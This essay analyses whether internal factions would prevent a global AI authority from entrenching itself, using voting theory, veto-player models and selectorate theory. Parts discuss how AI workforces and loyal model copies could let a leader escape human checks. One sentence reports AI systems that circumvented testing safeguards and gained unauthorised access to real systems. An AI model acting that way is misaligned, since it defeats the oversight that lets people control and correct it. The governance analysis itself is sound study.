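# Internal factions as a barrier to a permanent global AI authority

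## What the argument from factions claims

A global AI authority is a hypothetical international body with binding power over who may build or run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters usually argue that an AI system able to break into computer networks or help design a weapon endangers every country, while a national regulator can act only on its own territory. Critics reply that a body strong enough to stop any state or company from building dangerous AI might also be able to prevent its own abolition. They fear entrenchment, in which those under an institution can no longer remove or reverse its power.

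According to the argument from factions, a global AI authority would be too divided to make its rule permanent. Rival states would staff it, its departments would compete for budgets, and ambitious officials would gather followings, so they would never agree on anything for long enough to entrench their power. If this is right, one of the strongest objections to a global authority becomes much weaker. But founders who rely on the argument may leave out expiry dates and exit rights, which would have protected everyone if it proved wrong.

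### International AI institutions at the end of 2026

The closest thing so far to a plan for a permanent global AI authority is a request from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who has no power to impose it. On 23 November 2026 he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), which covered an AI safety summit in Barbados. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he repeated the call at the Security Council, asking for common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and common methods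 to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The UN has two new AI bodies, but neither can forbid anything. One is a scientific panel that gives all governments the same evidence, and the other is a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and GDN Online noted that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

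Groups of states have been signing agreements outside the UN. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration, on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It commits the signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models but leaves oversight with "competent national authorities" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement.

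An earlier statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came closer to proposing an institution. Published in September, it carried a request from a group of leaders that UN members explore creating a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The leaders did not ask for a body that could license or punish projects, and they did not specify a voting rule. As of 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The number of countries had passed 30 by mid-October, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*.

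China has sponsored its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In November China became the first state to ratify the agreement. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was still working to bring it into operation. Its stated purpose is cooperation and capacity-building, mostly for poorer countries.

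The camps from which a global authority would have to draw its members are already visible, though they overlap. Kazakhstan, for example, signed both the Nordic-led call and the Shanghai agreement. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman doubts that anyone is in a position to build such an authority. His *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) describes international responses to AI as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding, and objects to the habit of writing about what "we" should do. States and AI companies hold different kinds of power, he argues, and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end. He also thinks that major changes in world institutions have needed a crisis, as the League of Nations needed the First World War. Chesterman's doubts are about founding an authority. The argument from factions extends them to an authority that already exists, on the grounds that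 members who had no common purpose before joining have no clear reason to develop one afterwards.

### Three kinds of faction

Here, a faction is a group inside an institution that acts together for aims other members do not share. A global AI authority might have a council in which member states vote, a director-general, and a secretariat of permanent staff. The member states are the staff's principals, meaning they delegate the work and may instruct or dismiss whoever does it. The next three examples are invented.

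A *national bloc* is a faction made up of member states or their delegates. For example, delegates from seven states that make AI chips might meet the evening before each council session and then vote together against every proposal to inspect chip factories.

A *bureaucratic faction* forms around a department or staff group. For example, the authority's inspectors, who come from forty countries, might decide that the licensing department approves too much. They might then hold back their findings until the licensing officers have no time to respond, and lobby friendly delegates for a larger inspection budget.

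A *personal faction* forms around an individual leader. For example, a deputy director might hire three hundred of the staff over ten years. If she then falls out with the director-general, the people she hired might leak his memos and later work on her campaign for his job.

The inspectors' quarrel does not follow national lines, and the deputy's followers might drop it tomorrow if she made peace. The chip-making states, by contrast, have treasuries, armies and territory outside the institution, which no reorganisation of the secretariat can take away. If software did the inspectors' work, there would be no inspectors to form a faction, but the change would not affect the seven governments.

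### The argument in steps

The sceptic's case needs one more term. An institution has a *stable will* if it keeps a consistent set of aims and acts on them over time. The phrase implies no group mind. It covers any arrangement, including a dictator or a well-drilled party, that makes decisions in year thirty serve the same ends as decisions in year one. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

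1. People from rival states would steer a global AI authority as delegates and staff it as officials.
2. Those people would disagree persistently about what the authority should do, and they would form national blocs, bureaucratic factions and personal factions to get their way.
3. An institution whose members disagree in this way cannot hold a stable will for long.
4. An institution can entrench itself only if it holds a stable will for long. It must choose like-minded successors, refuse reforms and punish defectors for decades on end.
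5. So a global AI authority would not entrench itself.

The conclusion follows if the steps are true, but it concerns only whether a global AI authority can entrench itself. An authority that never does so could still do a great deal of harm in fifteen years, and the argument does not apply to a single state that seizes control of AI without such an authority.

Older writers have made similar arguments, mostly on other grounds. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a plurality of independent states to one universal monarchy. He held that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and that a soulless despotism kills off the seeds of good and finally falls into anarchy. His argument there is about the size of the government and at most implies a role for faction. His order of events should also worry sceptics of a permanent global authority, since the despotism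 comes before the collapse.

James Madison's tenth *Federalist* essay (1787) describes a mechanism closer to the one in the argument from factions. Madison feared that a majority faction would oppress everyone else. He recommended a large republic because it would contain so many parties and interests that a majority would rarely share a motive to oppress others or manage to act on it. With states in place of citizens, this reasoning makes up a good part of the argument from factions. But Madison was defending a constitution that he hoped would last, and he expected the variety of factions to restrain the people in power, not to dissolve the government.

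The economist Robin Hanson has asked on his blog whether a world government would rot, as he thinks firms, empires and large software systems tend to. He offers this as a reason to fear world government, because there would be no outside competitor to replace it. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in "Why a World State is Inevitable" (2003) that the struggle of people and states for recognition pushes the world towards a single state and would make that state stable once formed. Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt had left out human agency, since leaders can choose not to move towards a single state. Shannon's objection concerns whether a world state would form, so a critic who accepts it could still believe that such a state would last. The sceptic can draw some support from Kant, Madison and Hanson, but steps 3 and 4 as stated here need their own defence.

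### The opposing claim, and the two weakest steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take the contrary view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect rapid AI-driven growth to make global government more likely in one of two ways. One country or coalition may outgrow the rest of the world combined and become in effect its government, or the major powers may agree to stronger global institutions to manage the technology and avoid a race. Either way, they write, the constitution of a global government "could potentially last for an extremely long time", because it would face no competition from other states and would have the help of AI "lock-in mechanisms", their term for technologies that let a group fix its views and values.

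This is a claim about what is possible, and MacAskill and Moorhouse word it that way. They do not discuss factions inside the global government in that passage, but their reasons strongly challenge two steps in the sceptic's argument.

Step 4, that entrenchment requires a stable will, is more open to objection, because deadlock can also entrench an authority. In a deadlock, no proposal can win the votes it needs, so the existing arrangement continues. Suppose an authority has thirty members and its charter says that twenty must agree to change its powers. Eleven members like those powers as they are. The other nineteen detest them, and perhaps each other, but they are one vote short. The authority therefore goes on licensing and forbidding AI projects under rules that most of its members would scrap. Its divisions and its amendment rule keep it going without any common purpose. The eleven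 together act as a veto player (a person, state or body whose agreement is needed before the existing arrangement can change). Veto players have blocked many decisions in the UN Security Council over the decades.

Whether deadlock preserves the authority depends largely on the charter's default. If the same thirty members had to renew the authority every ten years by twenty votes, opponents would not even need a majority to end it. The eleven supporters would fall short of twenty, and the body would lapse. The same factions can therefore preserve the institution under one clause and end it under the other, so Step 4 cannot be right as a general rule. The sceptic can still make the weaker claim that deadlock preserves powers on paper, but somebody must enforce them against a state that walks out. This is a fair reply, and it makes the argument depend mainly on the enforcers.

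Step 1 concerns the authority's enforcers and assumes that they will be people. In an AI-run administration, AI systems would do most of the staff's work, including drafting, inspection, enforcement and security. These systems might not form departments with budgets to defend or attach themselves to a patron. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal automated forces would let leaders depend on a much smaller ruling coalition, meaning the people whose cooperation a leadership needs to stay in power. They add that a regime could store a snapshot of a loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. If the copies work as described, the workforce's aims would not drift as they do when human officials retire and their successors want other things.

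That "if" matters, because AI staff may not be dependable. The leaders behind the September call complained of AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Political conflict would also continue under automation, but it would shift to the AI staff's instructions, meaning the goals, rules and chain of command that the systems are built to follow. National blocs would fight over those as hard as they now fight over senior appointments.

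The two weaknesses are worse in combination. If the blocs agree on a set of instructions at the founding and never agree on anything again, deadlock protects the instructions and the AI staff keep enforcing them. A stable will would have to exist only long enough for the blocs to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar commitment technology, AI "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement between states indefinitely, even if both sides come to regret it.

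### The voting rule is a design choice

How factions would affect a global AI authority depends on the voting rules in its charter, because these determine what happens in a deadlock. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* reports that international bodies began with unanimity and that technical unions moved to majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more, spread after the First World War and shaped the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank after the Second. In Forethought's assessment, unanimity makes joining safer for states, because others can seldom exploit them, and brings high compliance. However, it makes decisions slow, while majority voting is quick. Security bodies have tended towards unanimity, which suggests that great powers would ask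 for it in an AI authority.

One earlier scheme tried to limit vetoes. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. The five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any UN enforcement action, and Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use that veto to shield itself from punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. He asked for no change to the veto on other subjects. The Soviet Union responded within days with a plan to ban atomic weapons first, and it refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the Commission approved a report along Baruch's lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The scheme then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet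 veto still applied.

Baruch's rule is a problem for the argument from factions. The Soviet Union would have been a permanently hostile faction inside the authority, backed by a large army but unable to block a penalty by voting. States friendly to the United States held most of the seats in the UN of 1946, so without the veto, division would not have restrained the majority. Soviet diplomats understood this. Their refusal also points to a limit on the danger, because states that expect to be outvoted may decline to join, and an authority with full power over its members may never gain the members that matter.

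Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested in 2025 that an international project to build human-level AI might copy Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Western governments set up in 1964. Intelsat members had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member began with about 61 per cent, but important decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or about 73.5 per cent. Neither the Americans nor the other members, with 39 per cent between them, could pass such a decision alone. An AI authority built this way would give one state a permanent veto, and any deadlock would tend to preserve whatever that state had accepted at the start.

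Komaitis accepts the September call's demand for testing and independent evaluation but questions its proposed new body. He prefers a network of separate organisations to a single institution. His model is the internet, where one group writes technical standards and regional registries hand out addresses. Factions would matter less in such a network because there would be less to capture, but it would also have no obvious way to stop a determined state.

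Other designs deliberately distribute the power to stop an AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states will deter one another from a dash for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. A further design extends their idea by adding a single international organisation, which would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites under a strong executive. Member states would keep remote off-switches, and a minority of them, for example 30 per cent, could shut the computers down. States with the means could also bomb the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason.

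A rule that lets 30 per cent of members stop AI development is also a supermajority rule for continuing it, since development goes on only while more than 70 per cent leave the switch alone. Disagreement between blocs would therefore tend to shut down the computers, whereas in the thirty-member example it kept the licensing going. This protects members against an organisation that turns its AI systems on them, provided that the switches work and the organisation cannot secretly disable them. It protects less well against permanence, because turning off the computers does not repeal the ban on building others elsewhere. If repeal needs broad agreement, a bloc that likes the ban can keep it in force even after the data centres have shut down.

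## Models of group decision: can a divided body have one will?

According to step 3 of the sceptic's argument, an institution whose members persistently disagree cannot hold a stable will for long. Scholars have studied versions of this claim since the eighteenth century, mostly as applied to courts, parliaments and federations. The claim is true under some voting rules and false under others.

### Majorities that go in circles

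A hypothetical global AI authority has thirty members in three national blocs of ten. It must choose one of three policies for the most capable AI systems: pause their development, license developers one at a time, or leave development unrestricted. The blocs rank these policies differently.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Licence | Free |
| B | Licence | Free | Pause |
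| C | Free | Pause | Licence |

If the council votes between a pause and licensing, the pause wins 20 to 10 with the support of blocs A and C. Licensing beats free development by the same margin, with the support of A and B. Yet free development beats a pause 20 to 10, because B and C prefer it. Whichever policy the authority adopts, 20 members would prefer one of the alternatives.

The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. Each bloc in the example has a clear ranking and could keep it for fifty years while the authority went from a pause to free development, then to licensing, then back to a pause, with a proper majority for every change. The institution would have no constant aim even though its members did, as step 3 predicts.

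A cycle also gives power to whoever decides the order of votes. The chair might put two options to a vote, then put the winner against the third. If all members vote for what they prefer, the option the chair holds back always wins. A chair who wants licensing therefore starts with a vote between a pause and free development. Free development wins that vote, then loses to licensing.

Bloc C, which likes licensing least, might anticipate this and vote for the pause in the first round, because a pause can beat licensing and free development cannot. But a chair who expects tactical voting only has to change the order of the votes. If free development is held back until the second round, blocs A and B have reason to send licensing through the first, and it wins the second. A director-general who controlled the agenda for twenty years could make the authority follow her own policy consistently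 for all that time.

A better voting method would not remove the difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that, with three or more options, no method of combining members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of the following conditions. The method must produce a consistent group ranking whatever the members' rankings are. It must rank one option above another if every member does. Its ordering of any two options must depend only on how the members order those two. No single member's ranking may always prevail. Without the last condition, the authority could meet the other three by copying one member's ranking.

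In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a more alarming theorem about policies that vary in two or more ways at once, such as how much computing power a developer may use and how often inspectors visit. He assumed that each voter has an ideal combination and prefers policies closer to it. Except in a few neatly balanced cases, no policy then beats all the others, and a chair can lead the voters from any policy to any other, however extreme, through a series of majority votes.

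Something similar happens when members share out a resource. If the three blocs split ninety units of permitted computing power equally, A and B can vote themselves 45 each. C can then offer B 60 units and keep 30. A, left with nothing, can offer C an even split at B's expense. Two blocs can overturn any division, because some bloc always has something that the other two could take.

Real councils are steadier than this. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) draws on later work about the "yolk", a small circle in the middle of the voters' ideal points. If the yolk has radius *r* and the current policy is at distance *d* from its centre, a majority can replace that policy only with one less than *d* + 2*r* from the centre. A single vote can therefore move policy outwards by at most 2*r*. With a radius of 0.05, a chair would need at least ten votes to move policy one unit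 further out, and someone would probably notice the attempt.

The yolk usually shrinks as the number of voters with distinct positions grows. Thirty independent members would tend to have a small one. If they vote as three disciplined blocs, they have only three distinct positions, and majority decisions can shift further. On this model the sceptic is right that factions make decisions less stable, but bloc discipline causes the instability more than disagreement does.

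Some disagreements produce no cycle. Licensing falls between a pause and free development, yet bloc C likes it least, perhaps because it expects richer rivals to run the licensing office. If C ranked licensing second, licensing would beat both alternatives. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that no cycle occurs whenever options lie along one line and voters like them less the further they are from their favourite. The favourite of the middle (median) voter then wins. Cycles also seem to be rare in actual elections. A dispute about how strict to be with AI developers might fit on one line, but a dispute about who gets the computing power would not.

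### Contradictory verdicts, and List and Pettit's remedy

An authority also has to apply its rules to particular cases, and a divided council can contradict itself in doing so even without a voting cycle. Suppose it may punish a developer only if the developer broke a computing limit and did so deliberately. Bloc B thinks the developer broke the limit by accident. Bloc C thinks the developer meant to exceed the limit but failed.

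| Bloc | Did it break the limit? | Did it mean to? | Punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Twenty members accept that the developer broke the limit and twenty accept that it did so intentionally, but twenty vote against punishment. Each bloc has reasoned correctly, but the council as a whole has accepted two premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them.

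Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts with several judges. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) extended it to any group that gives reasons for its decisions and called it the "discursive dilemma". It arises when a majority accepts each premise but no majority accepts all of them. In this example, only bloc A accepts both premises.

The council could vote directly on punishment, in which case the developer is not punished. Or it could vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from them, in which case the developer is punished. The second method can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and might give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to give it up if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different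 one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every premise passes by two votes to one.

A group cannot avoid inconsistency simply by refusing to discuss its reasons, because its past decisions increasingly constrain later ones. Pettit's example is a political party that votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending. In September it votes on whether to increase all other spending. A majority may well vote yes, even if each member has a coherent budget in mind, and the party's programme is then inconsistent. Pettit thinks a group that tolerates this will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders.

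Pettit and Christian List proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond simple majority voting. Any procedure that gives every member equal weight, treats all questions alike and accepts any consistent set of individual opinions will sometimes yield inconsistent group judgments. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can still become a single agent, with aims that it pursues consistently, if it adopts procedures that override some of its members' majority votes, such as voting on the premises. The council could instead keep its verdict and give up one of the premises, but Pettit points out that nobody will take a group seriously if it always revises its past commitments to suit its latest vote. In his account, the members' opinions and the procedures they accept fully determine what the group judges, so there is no need to suppose a mysterious group mind.

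This is a serious problem for step 3. If List and Pettit are right, an authority could punish developers on the same grounds in year thirty as in year one, even if most of its council objected to the verdict each time. The procedure would keep the verdicts consistent, even though the members disagreed as deeply as ever.

A faction can sabotage a vote on the premises by misrepresenting its beliefs. Bloc B opposes punishment, so it can pretend to believe that no breach took place. Only bloc A then votes yes on that question, the premise fails, and the developer goes unpunished. Critics of group agency argue that such outcomes can be explained only by members competing to control the group. A disciplined bloc is well placed to do this, and the procedure works as intended only if blocs vote honestly even when they can foresee the consequences.

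Pettit also concedes that a person who acts for a group always decides whether to put its aims ahead of their own. An official who thinks the council's verdict absurd might not send the penalty notice. He allows that members can endorse a group's procedures without voting on them, if they could leave or object and choose not to. An entrenched authority would have taken that choice away. It might still act consistently, but its members' silence would no longer count as endorsement.

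### What vetoes do to the same disagreements

The cycle between a pause, licensing and free development depends on two blocs being able to outvote the third. It survives if the charter requires twenty votes, because any two blocs have exactly twenty. If the charter requires twenty-one, no two blocs can pass anything, and the authority is deadlocked on whichever policy it already had, even though no one's preferences have changed.

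With twenty-one votes needed, no other split of the thirty members could restart the cycle among these three options. At most nine members could stay out of each majority, so at least three would have to support all three changes. Those members would themselves have to prefer a pause to licensing, licensing to free development, and free development to a pause.

Each bloc is now a veto player, like each permanent member of the UN Security Council. George Tsebelis built a general theory on this idea. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) compares presidential and parliamentary governments, and two-party and multi-party systems, by their capacity to change policy. That capacity falls as the number of veto players rises and as their preferences move apart.

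Suppose policy is a point on a line from 0 (a total ban on training frontier models) to 1 (no restrictions). Three equal blocs sit at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and each prefers policies closer to its own position. If the rule is now at 0.4 and every bloc must agree to a change, the bloc at 0.2 will refuse to loosen it and the other two will refuse to tighten it. No rule from 0.2 to 0.9 can change, because at least one bloc would object. Under majority rule, policy settles on 0.5, because two of the three blocs prefer it to any given alternative.

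| Blocs | Rule | Policies that nobody can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Majority | 0.5 only |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Unanimity | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | Unanimity | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Majority (three of four) | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Unanimity | 0.0 to 0.9 |

Under unanimity, a new bloc at 0.0 widens the fixed range, but a new bloc at 0.4 makes no difference, because any change that suits the blocs at both 0.2 and 0.9 also suits everyone between them. Tsebelis calls this absorption. It means that the number of veto players can be a misleading guide to how easily an authority can change its rules. An authority with forty like-minded veto players could change them more easily than one with two whose positions are far apart.

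Outside the fixed range, the power to make proposals matters again. If the rule starts at 0.1, all three original blocs want to loosen it, but the bloc at 0.2 will accept nothing beyond 0.3. The result is 0.2 if that bloc writes the proposal, and almost 0.3 if the bloc at 0.9 does.

Absent members can have much the same effect as hostile ones. Suppose the charter requires twenty votes out of thirty and six members boycott the council. Twenty of the remaining twenty-four, or 83 per cent, must then agree. Tsebelis describes this problem in the European Parliament, which needs an absolute majority of all its members to pass some amendments. If a third of them are absent, three-quarters of those present must agree. The Parliament's leaders tried to address this by concentrating votes on Wednesdays.

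A veto over one procedure may also achieve little if the same measure can be adopted through another. When François Mitterrand was president of France and his opponents controlled parliament, he refused to sign their government's ordinances. They introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that stable policy makes judges and bureaucrats more independent, so deadlock among the members may also give the staff more power. Suppose the council has set the rule at 0.3 and the licensing department interprets it so generously that it works like 0.8. Under majority rule, the blocs at 0.2 and 0.5 would vote to correct this. Under unanimity, the bloc at 0.9 can block the correction. A bureaucratic faction could therefore run much of the authority's policy because the national blocs disagree, and if that faction held together, it might have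 the stable will that the council lacks.

The theory also partly supports the sceptic. Tsebelis expects governments or whole regimes to become less secure when they cannot change policy, since people who cannot reform an arrangement may replace it. In a parliamentary system this usually brings down the government, while in a presidential system it may endanger the constitution itself. Vetoes that protect a rule for twenty years may therefore provoke a revolt against the institution behind it, depending on how easily its members can revolt.

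### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), Fritz Scharpf examined how institutions become stuck even though most of those involved find the results poor. He compared West German federalism with the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In both, central decisions depended directly on the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments.

Scharpf's key point is that founding a common institution changes what happens when governments disagree. Before it exists, each government can go its own way. Once it exists and is hard to leave, the common policy stays in force unless all the members agree to change or abolish it. The veto that made joining safe therefore lets any member that still prefers the policy to the alternatives block reform.

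His main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept farm prices high. It produced huge surpluses, and Europeans paid for it through expensive food and through taxes that covered storage and disposal. It also failed to give small farmers an acceptable income. The policy survived because some governments gained from it, and because West Germany, which paid much of the cost, wanted high prices for its farmers and a common market for its industry. Similarly, an AI authority's computing limit might become pointless once developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with less hardware, yet a state that profited from the limit could keep it in force.

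The trap is also self-reinforcing. In the 1970s the German federal government needed the states' help against unemployment and inflation. The states were willing to compromise on policy, but in return they got more money and more control over joint decisions. The federal government could have started a constitutional conflict, but with urgent problems to solve it preferred the deal. An AI authority in the middle of a crisis would face the same temptation to secure cooperation by strengthening vetoes.

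Scharpf summed up the European result as "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". He called the arrangement a local optimum for everyone with the power to change it. Small reforms would leave some of them worse off, so only a large change, an outside shock or a dramatic decline in performance was likely to break the pattern. He did not extend the argument to one-off agreements or associations that members can easily leave.

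Later events partly support Scharpf's argument and partly count against it. Scharpf (2005) reports in *No exit from the joint decision trap?* that a high-powered German commission began work on reforming the federal system in 2003 but failed to agree. Germany did pass a reform in 2006, however. In the 1980s, European governments unanimously agreed to use qualified majorities, meaning more than half the votes but less than all, for many decisions on the common market. Scharpf doubted at the time that this would make much difference, but Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of pieces of legislation and a single market within five years. So governments sometimes give up vetoes that obstruct something they badly want. But the European governments kept unanimity for changes to the treaties, which are the closest parallel to a charter that gives an AI authority its powers.

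### Having no stable will and being unable to change

Division among factions can make decisions unstable under majority rule, but it makes existing arrangements hard to change when factions hold vetoes. An institution can therefore be permanent without having a stable will.

One institution can easily have both problems. If the thirty-member authority needed sixteen votes to set its AI policy but twenty-one to amend its charter, the three blocs could move it from a pause to free development to licensing and back to a pause, while its legal power to adopt each policy stayed unchanged. For step 4 of the sceptic's argument, the threshold for amending the charter matters far more than the disagreements over policy.

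An unchangeable charter may still govern very little in practice. If the computing limit becomes obsolete and nobody can update it, developers may work around it. Unlike a deadlocked council, a dictator or a loyal party could adapt the rules to keep control. The sceptic can fairly say that deadlock gives an authority a weaker kind of permanence, which new technology could gradually undermine.

All these models treat preferences as fixed. Experimenters can arrange that in a laboratory by paying people for particular outcomes, but governments' preferences change as they lose elections and learn from disasters. Suppose the AI policy stands at 0.7 and a serious accident moves the blocs from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. All three now want a stricter rule, so the deadlock ends. Governments can also trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, which a model with a single policy line cannot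 represent. Ganghof (2003) reviewed studies of veto players and separated those that measured what the players wanted from those that assumed it. The distinction matters because a veto player who likes a proposal won't block it. Treating the preferences of rival powers as roughly constant may be reasonable over a decade, but it is a guess over a century.

The models also assume that people obey the rules, and Europe's history shows that they may not. The European Community's treaty allowed qualified majority votes long before the 1980s, but an informal agreement, the Luxembourg compromise, had made unanimity the norm. Scharpf also notes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher won significant changes because they could plausibly threaten to leave. A state with its own army and chip factories could make the same threat to an AI authority, and the outcome would again depend on the enforcers.

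## Models of ruling coalitions and the effect of replacing people with AI

The director-general of a global AI authority would need other people to carry out orders, such as an order to inspect a chip factory. Models of voting leave these people out, but political scientists who study dictatorships have built theories around what leaders must give them and what they can do if a leader stops giving it. A global AI authority would not begin as a dictatorship, and its officials could resign and go home. But if it had escaped the control of courts and member states, its own staff and allies would be among the last people able to stop it.

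### What a supporter costs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) presents a later version, which distinguishes two groups within a population. The *selectorate* is the people who have a real say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the leader's supporters. The *winning coalition*, which other writers call the ruling coalition, is the supporters a leader cannot do without.

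The leader pays for public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, which go only to the coalition. A rival tries to win over coalition members, and in the model a single defection brings the leader down. The rival can offer generous rewards now but cannot credibly promise to continue them, because once in office he will rebuild the coalition from the people he likes best. If the coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*, a defector's chance of a lasting place is *W*/*S*. The leader's current supporters already have a lasting place, so she can keep them while giving them less than the rival offers.

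The model gives the size of the discount. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that satisfaction rises with the square root of the reward. If both candidates would supply the same public goods, the leader survives as long as

√*z* ≥ √*ẑ* × (1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δW*/*S*),

where *z* is her payment to each supporter, *ẑ* is the rival's best offer, and *δ* is the weight supporters put on next year compared with this year. Let *δ* be one half. A director-general who needs 15 supporters from a selectorate of 30 must pay each of them about 44 per cent of the rival's offer. If she needs only 3 of the 30, about 28 per cent is enough. The rival's best offer uses up the whole budget for private rewards, so she can keep 56 per cent of that budget for her own purposes in the first case and 72 per cent in the second.

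Automation could reduce the number of supporters the director-general needs from 15 to 3. Perhaps twelve of them ran departments whose staff she could not replace, and AI systems now do that work. She can keep the other three loyal with smaller rewards, because their chance of a lasting place under a rival has fallen from one in two to one in ten. She would lose this advantage if automation also shrank the selectorate from 30 to 6, since 3 supporters would again be half of it. The theory also allows for coalitions of blocs, as a speaker mentioned in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*. In a global authority, the director-general might lose ten supporters at once after a quarrel with one government.

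Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested how governments respond to the threat of revolution. Governments whose revenue required little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid, tended to cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while other governments tended to provide more public goods and to democratise. An authority funded by licence fees and run with AI labour would resemble the oil states. The effect would probably be stronger for such an authority, because an oil state still needs human soldiers to guard its wells.

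### When allies can restrain a leader

Selectorate theory is mainly about what leaders must give their supporters to keep them loyal. Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) instead models a dictator who uses his position to gain power at the expense of the allies who put him there, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. No court can enforce the agreement between them. The threat of a coup is credible, since insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

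Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still restrain them somewhat by threatening to rebel, from established autocrats, who have gained so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Leaders become established through a series of small power grabs. Allies who are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed may let each one pass, and after several they are too weak to resist. Stalin became an established autocrat, but Svolik expects few leaders to do so. A director-general with AI staff might find it easier, since she could present the automation of each department as a way to save money.

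*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) presents a related model, in which a ruler controls some share of all the power in a country and needs a larger share to stay in office. If he has 30 per cent and needs 60, he must recruit allies who hold another 30. Everyone else holds 70 per cent, so they could form a government without him, and this possibility gives his allies leverage over him.

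If an AI workforce raises the leader's share to 45 per cent, he still needs allies with another 15. But the others now have only 55 per cent and can no longer form a government without him. His allies could refuse to cooperate, in which case nobody would govern, but they could not replace him. Once he passes 60 per cent, he does not need them. In this example, the allies lose their strongest threat, which is to replace him, when his share reaches 40 per cent, well before he can govern without them.

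Even when a rebellion is possible, each ally has to guess whether enough others will join. Boix and Svolik assume that each ally has a different private estimate of what a challenger would offer. If the estimates are close together, an ally joins when the challenger's offer exceeds *ρ* × (*b* + *r*), where *ρ* is the fraction of allies needed for success, *b* is the reward for staying loyal, and *r* is the punishment for a failed rebellion.

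Suppose half the allies must join a rebellion for it to succeed, and the reward and the punishment are both 1. An ally then rebels for any offer above 1. If the ruler cheats and pays nothing, an offer above 0.5 is enough, so he has a reason to keep paying. Now suppose AI systems run his security force, so that 90 per cent of the allies must join and the punishment rises to 3. Even allies who receive nothing will stay loyal unless a challenger offers more than 2.7, so the ruler can cheat them quite safely.

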